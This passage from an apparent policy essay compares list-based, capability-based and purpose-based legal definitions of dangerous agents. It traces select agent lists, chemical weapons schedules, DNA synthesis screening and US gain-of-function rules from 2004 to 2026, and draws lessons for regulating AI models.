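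A review that the law requires every two years had therefore taken almost five. Such delays can leave dangerous agents off the list, and they also keep some agents on it too long. The 2024 proposals included removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Scientists had complained for years that the listing obstructed research on animal vaccines. The CDC can act faster when it is worried enough. In November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses through an interim rule that took effect immediately.

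### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how useful they are in peacetime.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, though not usually in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Each year, governments must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and OPCW inspectors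 may visit the larger producers.

A company can make phosgene if it tells the authorities how much it makes. This is a useful model for AI because lawmakers can attach light duties to listed items that are dangerous but valuable, and prohibit only the few that have almost no good use.

Some toxic chemicals are too useful to list. Chlorine isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although armies used it in the First World War and the OPCW has found that it was used as a weapon again in the Syrian civil war. Waterworks and factories everywhere depend on it, so inspectors could not keep track of it all. Using it as a weapon is still illegal because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, listed or not.

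### What the lists left out

On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent from the group known as Novichok. Soviet chemists had developed the group decades earlier, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, had spoken about it publicly in the early 1990s, but it was still not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time of the attack. In 2013, scientific advisers to the OPCW, which implements the convention, said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed.

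The treaty's members agreed to add them in November 2019, their first change to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and more than 25 years after Mirzayanov's disclosures. Part of the difficulty is that governments can't list a secret weapon without revealing what it is.

Listing the agents earlier probably wouldn't have saved the Skripals, because a state willing to poison people abroad won't declare the poison to inspectors. But it would have required every member to declare any stocks and production sites, which would have given inspectors something to check. The omission would have been much worse if the treaty had banned only the chemicals in its schedules, since the agents would then have been legal to hold.

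The horsepox case is harder to fix by adding a name to a list. In 2017 it became public that a University of Alberta team had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Noyce, Lederman and Evans published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018 and presented it as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that isn't known to cause serious disease in people, and it was not a select agent.

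Critics mainly feared that the horsepox work showed how someone might recreate smallpox, which the world eradicated in 1980 and which only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep. The list included smallpox but didn't cover a project that made smallpox easier to obtain, because the list names viruses and the danger here was knowledge of how to make one. Adding horsepox to the list afterwards would have burdened vaccine researchers without withdrawing the knowledge already published.

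### The 85 percent clause

In 2004, Congress tried to cover relatives of the smallpox virus, with awkward results. The law, now section 175c of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to possess or make "variola virus", which causes smallpox, without the health secretary's authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison.

The statute defines the smallpox virus partly by capability, as a virus that can cause human smallpox. The definition also includes any "derivative" of variola major, one of the virus's two forms, that contains more than 85 percent of either form's gene sequence. Congress never explained why it added this second part, but it may have wanted to stop terrorists from altering smallpox enough to escape the definition.

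Vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, is closely related to the smallpox virus. By at least one method of comparison, vaccinia and similar viruses might share more than 85 percent of the smallpox virus's genetic sequence. Scientists disagreed about how to make the comparison and about which of these viruses had evolved from which. On a broad reading, a law against the smallpox virus could therefore have sent people to prison for 25 years for working with the smallpox vaccine. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended repealing the section, arguing that science at the time "precludes meaningful definition of an agent based solely on sequence homology", meaning similarity.

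Congress didn't repeal it. The health department instead asked Justice Department lawyers what the clause meant, and they replied in July 2008 with *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”*. Most of the twelve-page opinion is about the word "derivative", which the statute doesn't define, and it cites seven dictionaries. It concludes that a derivative must be something people have made from variola major or its components, so the law doesn't cover natural relatives such as vaccinia and cowpox, however similar they are.

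The lawyers admitted that the broader reading was not unreasonable, but they resolved the doubt with the rule of lenity, which gives an ambiguous criminal statute its narrower meaning so that people have fair warning of what is illegal. They also thought that nobody then working with the animal viruses could be guilty on any reading, because the crime requires knowledge and no one knew of a virus that had evolved from variola. The statute was therefore more likely to deter researchers from useful work than to send them to prison.

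The opinion guides federal prosecutors but doesn't bind the courts, and the 85 percent clause is still in the official text of the Code published by GovInfo. The number was meant to make the law precise, but there was no agreed way to measure similarity, so the lawyers interpreted the clause by where a virus came from instead. Their reading protects the vaccine, but it also means that a team repeating the horsepox work in the United States would not break this law, because it would not start from variola.

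### From names to genetic sequences

Scientists can revise a virus's name, but they can read its genetic sequence directly. In 2010 the US National Academies report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* examined whether regulators could use sequences to define select agents. This could mean predicting from an unfamiliar organism's sequence whether it will be dangerous, or the very different task of checking only whether the sequence is close enough to that of a listed agent to count as the same thing.

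The committee concluded that a germ's ability to cause disease could not be reliably predicted from its sequence alone, and would not be in the foreseeable future, because it depends on many genes working together and on the host. Classification was more realistic. Experts could define the range of sequences that belongs to each listed agent, which would give a clearer boundary than a name does. The list's main weakness would remain, because it would still not cover a dangerous organism that resembles nothing on it.

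Sequences are most useful for checking orders of synthetic DNA. When a laboratory orders a sequence, the company compares it with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches, staff look at who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and may then fill, refuse or report the order. Because a match only triggers a review, a false match means some delay for a legitimate customer, which is much milder overreach than the smallpox statute's threat of prison.

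*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening from voluntary government guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to a 2023 revision that the Biden administration made a condition of federal research funding. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the resulting framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on the health department's website. The order left the rules uncertain for well over a year.

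The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a sequence), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

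Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools for designing proteins weaken screening that relies on matching orders to listed sequences.

Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain both the list of sequences and the algorithm that compares orders with it. NIST will also test whether screening systems catch the orders they should, whereas suppliers previously mostly vouched for their own systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on NIST's capability-based benchmarks, which would judge a screener by its performance. Officials could then keep testing the system that includes the list, and might find an outdated entry before anyone exploited it.

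The policy's largest gap, which is unrelated to its list, is that it applies only to people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the whole market. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting mandatory screening. Hopkins thinks American requirements could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

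### Lists of techniques

A list can also name techniques. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. The technique was new, and nobody knew which experiments would be dangerous. But its use was easy to recognise, so it was a reasonable substitute for a direct measure of risk.

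Gene splicing became a worse indicator of danger as scientists learned more. Most gene-splicing experiments proved harmless, and by the early 1980s NIH had relaxed or removed the requirements for many of them. Meanwhile, the guidelines didn't cover a laboratory that grew a deadly natural bacterium without splicing any genes. The original wording also didn't cover DNA built chemically, without joining natural pieces. Once researchers could make such DNA, NIH had to extend the guidelines to synthetic molecules, which it did in 2013.

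NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy for laboratory research involving "biohazards". It would cover work that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

- natural microbes or parasites that cause disease in people
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, except plants
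- toxins, prions and similar proteins
- cells or organisms, except plants, that contain any of these

Natural pathogens would therefore come under the same policy as modified ones. Genetic modification stays on the list, but it no longer brings work under the policy unless the work also poses a risk. The draft thus combines a list with a capability-based definition.

The draft policy would lose some of the certainty that makes the existing guidelines easy to follow. A scientist knows whether an experiment uses recombinant DNA, but "potential risk" could cover much of biology. NIH means to limit the burden by matching oversight to risk, sending some projects to federal officials and leaving others with the institution or the investigator. It also asked whether its "risk groups", which rank microbes by the danger they pose, are still a good starting point when scientists are modifying those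 microbes. Comments closed on 19 October and the policy is still a draft, so the technique-based guidelines remain in force after 50 years.

### What a list could name in AI

The most obvious entries would be individual models. A regulator can identify a model exactly by computing a digital fingerprint of its weights, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The law would therefore need to cover altered versions, perhaps with something like the 85 percent clause.

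A statute might cover any model that shares more than 85 percent of its weights with a listed one. If a hospital fine-tuned a listed model to read scans and left most of the weights unchanged, its product could be illegal. If a company distilled the same model into a new one, the new model might share none of the weights and fall outside the statute. A test based on where a model came from, like the one the Justice Department used for smallpox, would work better against distillation. But developers train models on text from the internet, which now contains a great deal of writing by other models, so a court would have to decide how much of a listed model's output a new model could be trained on before it counted as a derivative.

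Frequent AI releases make this problem worse. A company that releases a new version every four months will release six in the two years that the law allows between reviews of the select agent list. It would have released about fourteen during the review that ended in 2025. Late listing is also less useful for AI than for biology. The SARS virus was as dangerous in 2012 as in 2003, so listing it was still worthwhile, but listing a nine-year-old AI model would matter little because its successors would be far more capable.

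Lawmakers could try to list a model "and its successors", much as the chemical schedules list whole families of chemicals. But chemists can define a family by a structure its members share, whereas a company decides for itself whether to call its next model a successor or give it a new name.

A list of architectures, the basic designs of models, would last longer. Most language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many specialised protein models use it too, so listing transformers would restrict some systems that campaigners want to protect. Companies could also avoid the rule by switching to another design. NIH's guidelines had the same problem with recombinant DNA, a category based on how scientists had made something rather than whether it was dangerous.

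Skills and uses don't change with each model release. The British draft lists four precursor skills, and the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses. A laboratory can tell from a virus's name whether it needs a licence, but a company has to test its model for a skill such as "gaining unauthorised access to computer systems", so that entry is only as clear as the test.

Lawmakers could instead list the specialised systems that remain legal. The DNA policy takes this approach with suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved ones. A list of permitted AI would have fewer loopholes, because anything new would be illegal until officials added it, but it would also delay useful tools. If a law had permitted AlphaFold 2 by name, officials would have had to add AlphaFold 3 before anyone could legally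 use it.

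## Definitions by capability in research on dangerous pathogens

A capability-based definition can cover a pathogen that nobody has named yet. The CDC took nine years to put the SARS virus on its list, but a rule about viruses that spread easily between people and make them seriously ill could have applied within months of the virus's discovery. Such a rule also fits the law's purpose better than a list does, because a laboratory can do hundreds of safe experiments on a listed virus, and a dangerous experiment may involve an unlisted one.

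The drawback of a definition by capability is that somebody has to predict what an experiment will produce. American officials have been trying to word that requirement for more than twenty years, and have usually reworded it after the existing rules worked badly for a particular experiment.

### Mousepox and the seven experiments of concern

In 2001 a team in Canberra reported that it had accidentally created a much deadlier form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people. The researchers had altered the virus to try to make mice infertile, because plagues of mice ruin crops in Australia. Instead, the altered virus killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated. The result raised fears that someone might do the same to smallpox.

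A list of human pathogens wouldn't have included mousepox, and a law based on purpose would have allowed the experiment because it was for pest control. A rule based on capability would have helped only if someone had foreseen the result, and the team had not. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued later that year in the *Journal of Virology*, which had published the experiment, that the team should have foreseen it because the outcome was predictable from earlier work.

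The US National Research Council soon set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how to keep biological research out of the hands of terrorists. In its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin. These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The report didn't tie these categories to particular pathogens, so they would apply to mousepox as well as smallpox.

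The committee wanted universities' own biosafety committees to do the reviews. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but had no general policy for reviewing such experiments until 2012.

### Bird flu and the list of 15

By 2011, two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. If it began to spread easily between people, it could cause a severe pandemic.

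Unlike the mousepox result, this one surprised nobody, because the scientists were trying to find out whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. But no rule had required anyone to ask beforehand whether the work was too dangerous. NIH had helped to pay for both projects. The advisory board examined them only after the scientists had sent their papers to journals, when the main question left was how much to publish. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that flu researchers then voluntarily halted such work until January 2013.

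On 29 March 2012 the government announced special oversight for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven effects. According to Akst in *Risky Research Review*, federal agencies immediately had to review all the research they funded on the 15 agents, which included H5N1. The government adapted the seven effects from the Fink committee's categories. It removed explicit mention of weapons and added making a population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an extinct agent.

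Adding a list of 15 agents to the capability test made the policy easier to apply, but the list left out relevant cases, as lists usually do. It did not include mousepox, so the policy would have missed one of the experiments that first made people worry about this kind of research.

A second policy, in September 2014, required universities to identify and review such research themselves, but kept the same list of 15 agents. The list included neither SARS nor MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, according to the Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014). A university official told the Associated Press that she expected the government to expand the list eventually.

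### The 2017 framework and the dispute over Wuhan

A month later the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for deciding whether to fund such experiments. Klotz and Koblentz, two scholars of biological weapons, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process was too weak.

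The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" without listing them. These were pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. Some vaccine and surveillance work was exempt. If NIH reasonably anticipated that a project would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, a panel at the health department weighed the project's risks and benefits before NIH could fund it.

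The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. Scientists may have proposed few experiments dangerous enough to need review, or NIH may not have passed on the proposals that mattered. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework gave funding agencies no standard for judging what was "reasonably anticipated". Officials could therefore apply the same words differently, and nobody could easily show that any of them was wrong.

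The argument about Wuhan centred on those words. NIH had used a New York non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance, to fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that altered bat coronaviruses related to SARS. Senator Rand Paul called this gain-of-function research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the part of NIH that paid for it, told the Senate in 2021 that it was not.

In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had unexpectedly become sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH had decided in advance that the framework didn't apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. The health department's panel therefore never reviewed the project.

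Paul and Fauci were using different definitions. In ordinary language, gain of function means giving a virus a new or stronger property, which includes making it more harmful to mice. The framework's definition depended on NIH's forecast, and NIH had forecast that the work wouldn't create a pandemic pathogen. In 2024, a House subcommittee asked Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He answered, "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did," but maintained that it was not the kind the government regulated. NIH has also argued that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have turned into it.

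NIH had a safeguard that required no forecast. Under the grant's terms, EcoHealth had to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH later complained that EcoHealth had not reported promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A rule like this can catch unexpected results, but it relies on people to report results that may cost them their funding.

### The 2024 policy

COVID-19 exposed another weakness in the framework's wording, which covered only pathogens likely to be highly virulent. The virus killed a tiny fraction of the people it infected, but millions overall. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the advisory board wanted the government to oversee a broader set of viruses. Critics of the plan objected, in Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* and elsewhere, that it didn't make clear which pathogens and experiments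 it covered, and that cautious universities would drop valuable projects as a result.

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a new policy that covered more studies than the existing rules but fewer than the advisers' plan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent to be covered, as long as it could spread uncontrollably and would probably cause at least moderate disease. For other dual-use research, the policy replaced the list of 15 agents with a much longer one. It also dropped the term "gain of function", which its drafters considered too vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

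More usefully, the policy supplied the standard that GAO had found missing. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident that it would happen, but outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely didn't count. Applying the standard still requires judgement, but the policy specifies whose judgement matters. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had criticised the government's earlier rules for years, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific".

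NIH (2025) had planned to implement the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to replace it.

### The 40 projects NIH suspended

The order revived the term "gain-of-function research," which the 2024 policy had abandoned, and added the word "dangerous." According to a summary by Stanford University, "dangerous gain-of-function research" meant research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes. Read literally, the definition didn't require the consequences to be bad. It also left little room for forecasts about the outcomes, since these counted only if the scientists were trying to produce them or had already done so.

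On 18 June, NIH (2025) issued a notice ending its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in foreign countries without adequate oversight. It suspended support for such research everywhere else. The University of Maine told its researchers that everyone with an NIH grant had 12 days, until 30 June, to search their own work for projects that met the definition.

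NIH suspended 40 projects that July. About half involved tuberculosis, according to the news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. These projects might still have met the order's wording, because drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes and also one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis. Other suspensions were stranger, since some of the projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and didn't use the viruses directly.

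Supporters of tighter control disliked the list too. Britschgi reported that almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses, although fear of an engineered virus was the main reason for the order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, counted dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu that he thought should have stopped. He said the NIH officials in charge of virology grants had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects.

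Ebright's explanation is an accusation, and the officials may have read the definition more narrowly than he did. Either way, NIH used the definition to suspend research on a treatable disease, while leaving alone much of the work that supporters wanted the order to cover. A list of viruses might have missed other research, but it probably would not have produced so odd a result.

### The policy of July 2026

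The White House was supposed to replace the 2024 policy by 2 September 2025, but the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later. The new policy describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". This is only partly right, because the 2017 framework had no list either. But the new policy does drop the lists in the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies, and it replaces all of these rules with one definition.

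The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research comes under the ban if it meets a condition about its consequences, discussed below, and it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's effect
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
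- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to far more than 15 agents. A "biological agent" can be any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm any living organism or spoil food, water or equipment. The new policy also covers mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. No one has made one, and the policy would bar federal funding for attempts to do so.

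This broad definition of an agent covers some harmless work. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria, and some doctors use them to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Read literally, the definition includes bacteriophages because they kill bacteria, which are living organisms. Changing which bacteria a bacteriophage infects would then be one of the seven outcomes.

Research like this falls outside the policy only if it doesn't meet the condition about consequences. The work must be of a kind that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a bacteriophage therapy presumably couldn't. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Information that others could misuse also counts. Someone who studies fungicide resistance in a wheat fungus may find it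 harder to rule all of this out, because the condition uses the word "could" and the policy sets no minimum probability.

Under a footnote to the definition, the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. Two scientists might therefore agree about what an experiment is likely to produce but disagree about whether the ban applies, because one expects more from the resulting vaccine.

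Enforcement starts with the scientist, who must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions. If it might, the scientist and a university panel of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks their answer. If the proposal is "potential" gain-of-function research that the agency may want to fund, the agency sends it to a new government-wide review board. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security.

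The ban applies only to federally funded research. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year, but a wholly private laboratory is only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take an act of Congress.

### Telling "dangerous" research from "potential" research

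The policy prohibits dangerous research but lets agencies fund potentially dangerous research after review, so an applicant's chance of funding depends on which definition the project meets. This table compares the two definitions.

| | "Dangerous" research | "Potential" research |
|---|---|---|
| Link to one of the seven outcomes | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | "could potentially result in" |
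| Consequences | "could result in significant negative societal consequences" | The same |
| Federal funding | Prohibited | Allowed if the review finds that the research is not dangerous |

Suppose that the university laboratory from the first example wants to weaken its animal virus for use in a vaccine. Its scientists see some chance that the virus will instead become able to infect people, which everyone agrees could have serious consequences. If the laboratory intended this result, it would know that its project was dangerous research. Because the result would be an accident, the project's classification depends on how likely that accident is.

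At one chance in ten, the project is at least potential research. An honest applicant couldn't tell from the policy whether that risk is "substantial", because the policy doesn't define the word or give a number. Most people would call a 10% risk of rain small and a 10% risk of a pandemic enormous, so they seem to consider the size of the harm when they decide whether a risk is substantial. The policy already covers the harm in its condition about consequences, so it's unclear whether the harm should count again here.

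The project probably belongs in neither category if the chance is one in a million. The policy defines one phrase about likelihood, "has the potential", in the same words that the 2024 policy used to define "reasonably anticipated". That definition requires a non-trivial likelihood and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But the definition of potential research uses a different phrase, "could potentially result in", so a reader has to assume that the two phrases mean the same thing.

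The defined phrase does appear in an instruction to scientists already doing federally funded work. They should halt if the research "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" gain-of-function research. The two layers of potential make this instruction hard to apply. Taken literally, it could stop an experiment because of a small chance that the experiment will come to have a small chance of a bad outcome.

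Some of this vagueness can be defended. Applicants don't have to separate dangerous research from potentially dangerous research on their own, because the local panel analyses both kinds and the central board's job is to tell them apart. Doubt should lead to a review and a delay, not an immediate penalty. The board will also write its own criteria and publish an annual report on its recommendations, so applicants may eventually learn from its decisions what "substantial" means. As with any standard, the first applicants would have to apply without past decisions to guide them.

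The defence works less well for the boundary between potential and ordinary research, because scientists have to judge for themselves where it lies. If they call their project ordinary and an official later disagrees, their university could lose its current federal funding and be barred from life-sciences grants for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when a recipient knowingly makes a false statement. The board may audit up to a quarter of the answers that deny any concern.

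These audits partly address Ebright's complaint that officials ignored risky projects. They also encourage caution, because nobody faces a comparable penalty for sending harmless work to the board or never proposing it.

The word "achieves" creates a separate problem, because an unexpected result can make research count as dangerous after it has begun. The scientist must then stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This seems a sensible way to handle a case like the mousepox experiment, which the policy couldn't have prohibited beforehand because the team didn't forecast the result. But the same penalties apply to failing to "recognize" unexpected dangerous research, so a scientist could be punished for not understanding a surprising result quickly enough.

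### The exemption for computational research

The policy does not prohibit work that scientists do entirely on computers, even "to design novel forms of biological agents". The exemption covers building software and models as well as using them, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. If a scientist applies for money to make or modify an agent designed on a computer, the usual rules apply to that step. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor the combination of AI and biology rather than ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

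The exemption makes good sense if the worry is an accident. A design can't leak from a laboratory and infect anyone, and the government can still refuse to fund the physical work. Without the exemption, the developers of a protein-structure predictor might have to forecast the consequences of everything their users could design with it.

Misuse is harder to deal with this way, because one person can design an agent and another can make it. A federally funded scientist could publish a dangerous design, and someone who takes no federal money could try to build it. The policy treats misusable information as a possible harm when it comes from a laboratory experiment, but it doesn't ban funding for computational work that produces the same information. It protects specialised software by exempting a method of research, without distinguishing dangerous programs from others.

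### How scientists and NIH responded

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, liked the new policy much less than the 2024 one. He told *Science* that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Lipsitch wants strict rules, but he couldn't tell from the definition whether the new policy provides them.

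Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. According to Huxiu's translation, she also objected that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. This objection would apply to any capability rule.

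The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to slow the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect and treat disease. This argument is reasonable for research whose main danger is an accident, but weaker where the danger lies in the published result, which safer facilities do not address.

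NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that some research is too risky to pay for, whatever its benefits. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a statement issued the day the policy was released, Bhattacharya (2026) wrote that dangerous gain-of-function research "can significantly endanger American lives". He made a better argument in the *Wall Street Journal*, pointing out that funding agencies would no longer assess their own projects. Under the 2017 framework, NIH decided which of its projects the health department's panel would review, and the Wuhan project shows how much could depend on that decision.

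ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, also presents the policy as simpler, with "a single, clear standard" in place of several "complex and subjective" ones. Scientists no longer have to work out which of several overlapping policies applies. But "substantial risk" is no less subjective than "reasonably anticipated", which the 2024 policy at least defined.

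Guidance from the agencies could remove some of the doubt. They had until 18 October (90 days from 20 July) to set up the board and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to universities. As of early December, they do not appear to have published the guidance or the names of the board's members. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to comply, according to Colorado State University's *Federal rulemaking*.

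The delay most affects scientists whose work NIH has already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the board exist. Some tuberculosis researchers have therefore waited more than a year to learn whether their work counts as dangerous, and the government has rewritten the definition in the meantime.

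### Who makes the forecast

The seven outcomes have changed little since the Fink report. Officials have made larger changes to which agents are covered and who predicts what an experiment will do.

| Rules | What they cover | Who makes the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | Seven kinds of experiment | University biosafety committees |
| 2012 policy | 15 agents combined with seven effects | Funding agencies |
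| 2014 policy | The same | Scientists and their universities |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Funding agencies, then a health department panel |
| 2024 policy | A longer list, and pathogens with pandemic potential | Scientists and universities, then funding agencies |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes in any biological agent | Scientists and universities, then a central board |

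A capability definition leaves most cases to whoever forecasts whether research meets it, whereas a list settles most cases in its text. The wording of the definition mainly determines how the forecaster has to explain the decision. NIH could fund the Wuhan work under the 2017 framework because its own staff forecast that the framework wouldn't apply. A panel of NIH's critics might well have made the opposite forecast under the same definition.

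Reformers have therefore focused much of their effort on who makes the forecasts. According to GAO, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in March 2025 to create an independent board with the power to approve or refuse funding for high-risk research. The board in the 2026 policy is a weaker version. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. It also relies on scientists, universities and agencies to refer the right proposals, except where it chooses to audit their answers.

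A capability-based AI law would face the same choice. Engineers working under the British draft bill could pause training to test the model, an advantage over a virologist with a grant application. But the virologist has to predict the result of only one experiment, while an AI company has to predict what customers will do with a model that can perform thousands of tasks and that others may fine-tune later.

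The company also has more reason than a virologist to make an optimistic forecast. A virologist who forecasts a dangerous result may lose a grant, but a company that does so may have to give up a model it has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

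## Definitions by purpose in weapons treaties and research exemptions

A ban on a purpose prohibits an aim, such as making weapons, whatever means people use to pursue it, so it doesn't depend on forecasts of what an experiment will produce. New technology can't make such a ban obsolete, because the ban also covers weapons made by unforeseen methods. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, a year before scientists first altered bacteria with recombinant DNA, and its members have never had to amend it to cover genetic engineering. The ban also allows peaceful research, even on the deadliest germs, but it is difficult to find out what somebody's purpose is.

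### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I of the convention, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies the types and quantities involved. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. (It has nothing to do with general-purpose AI.)

Because of the words about types and quantities, the test depends on things an inspector could count rather than on someone's state of mind. A clinic can justify a few vials of botulinum toxin, because doctors use tiny doses to treat muscle spasms, but nobody could justify a tonne. A brewery has no peaceful use for any quantity of plague bacteria.

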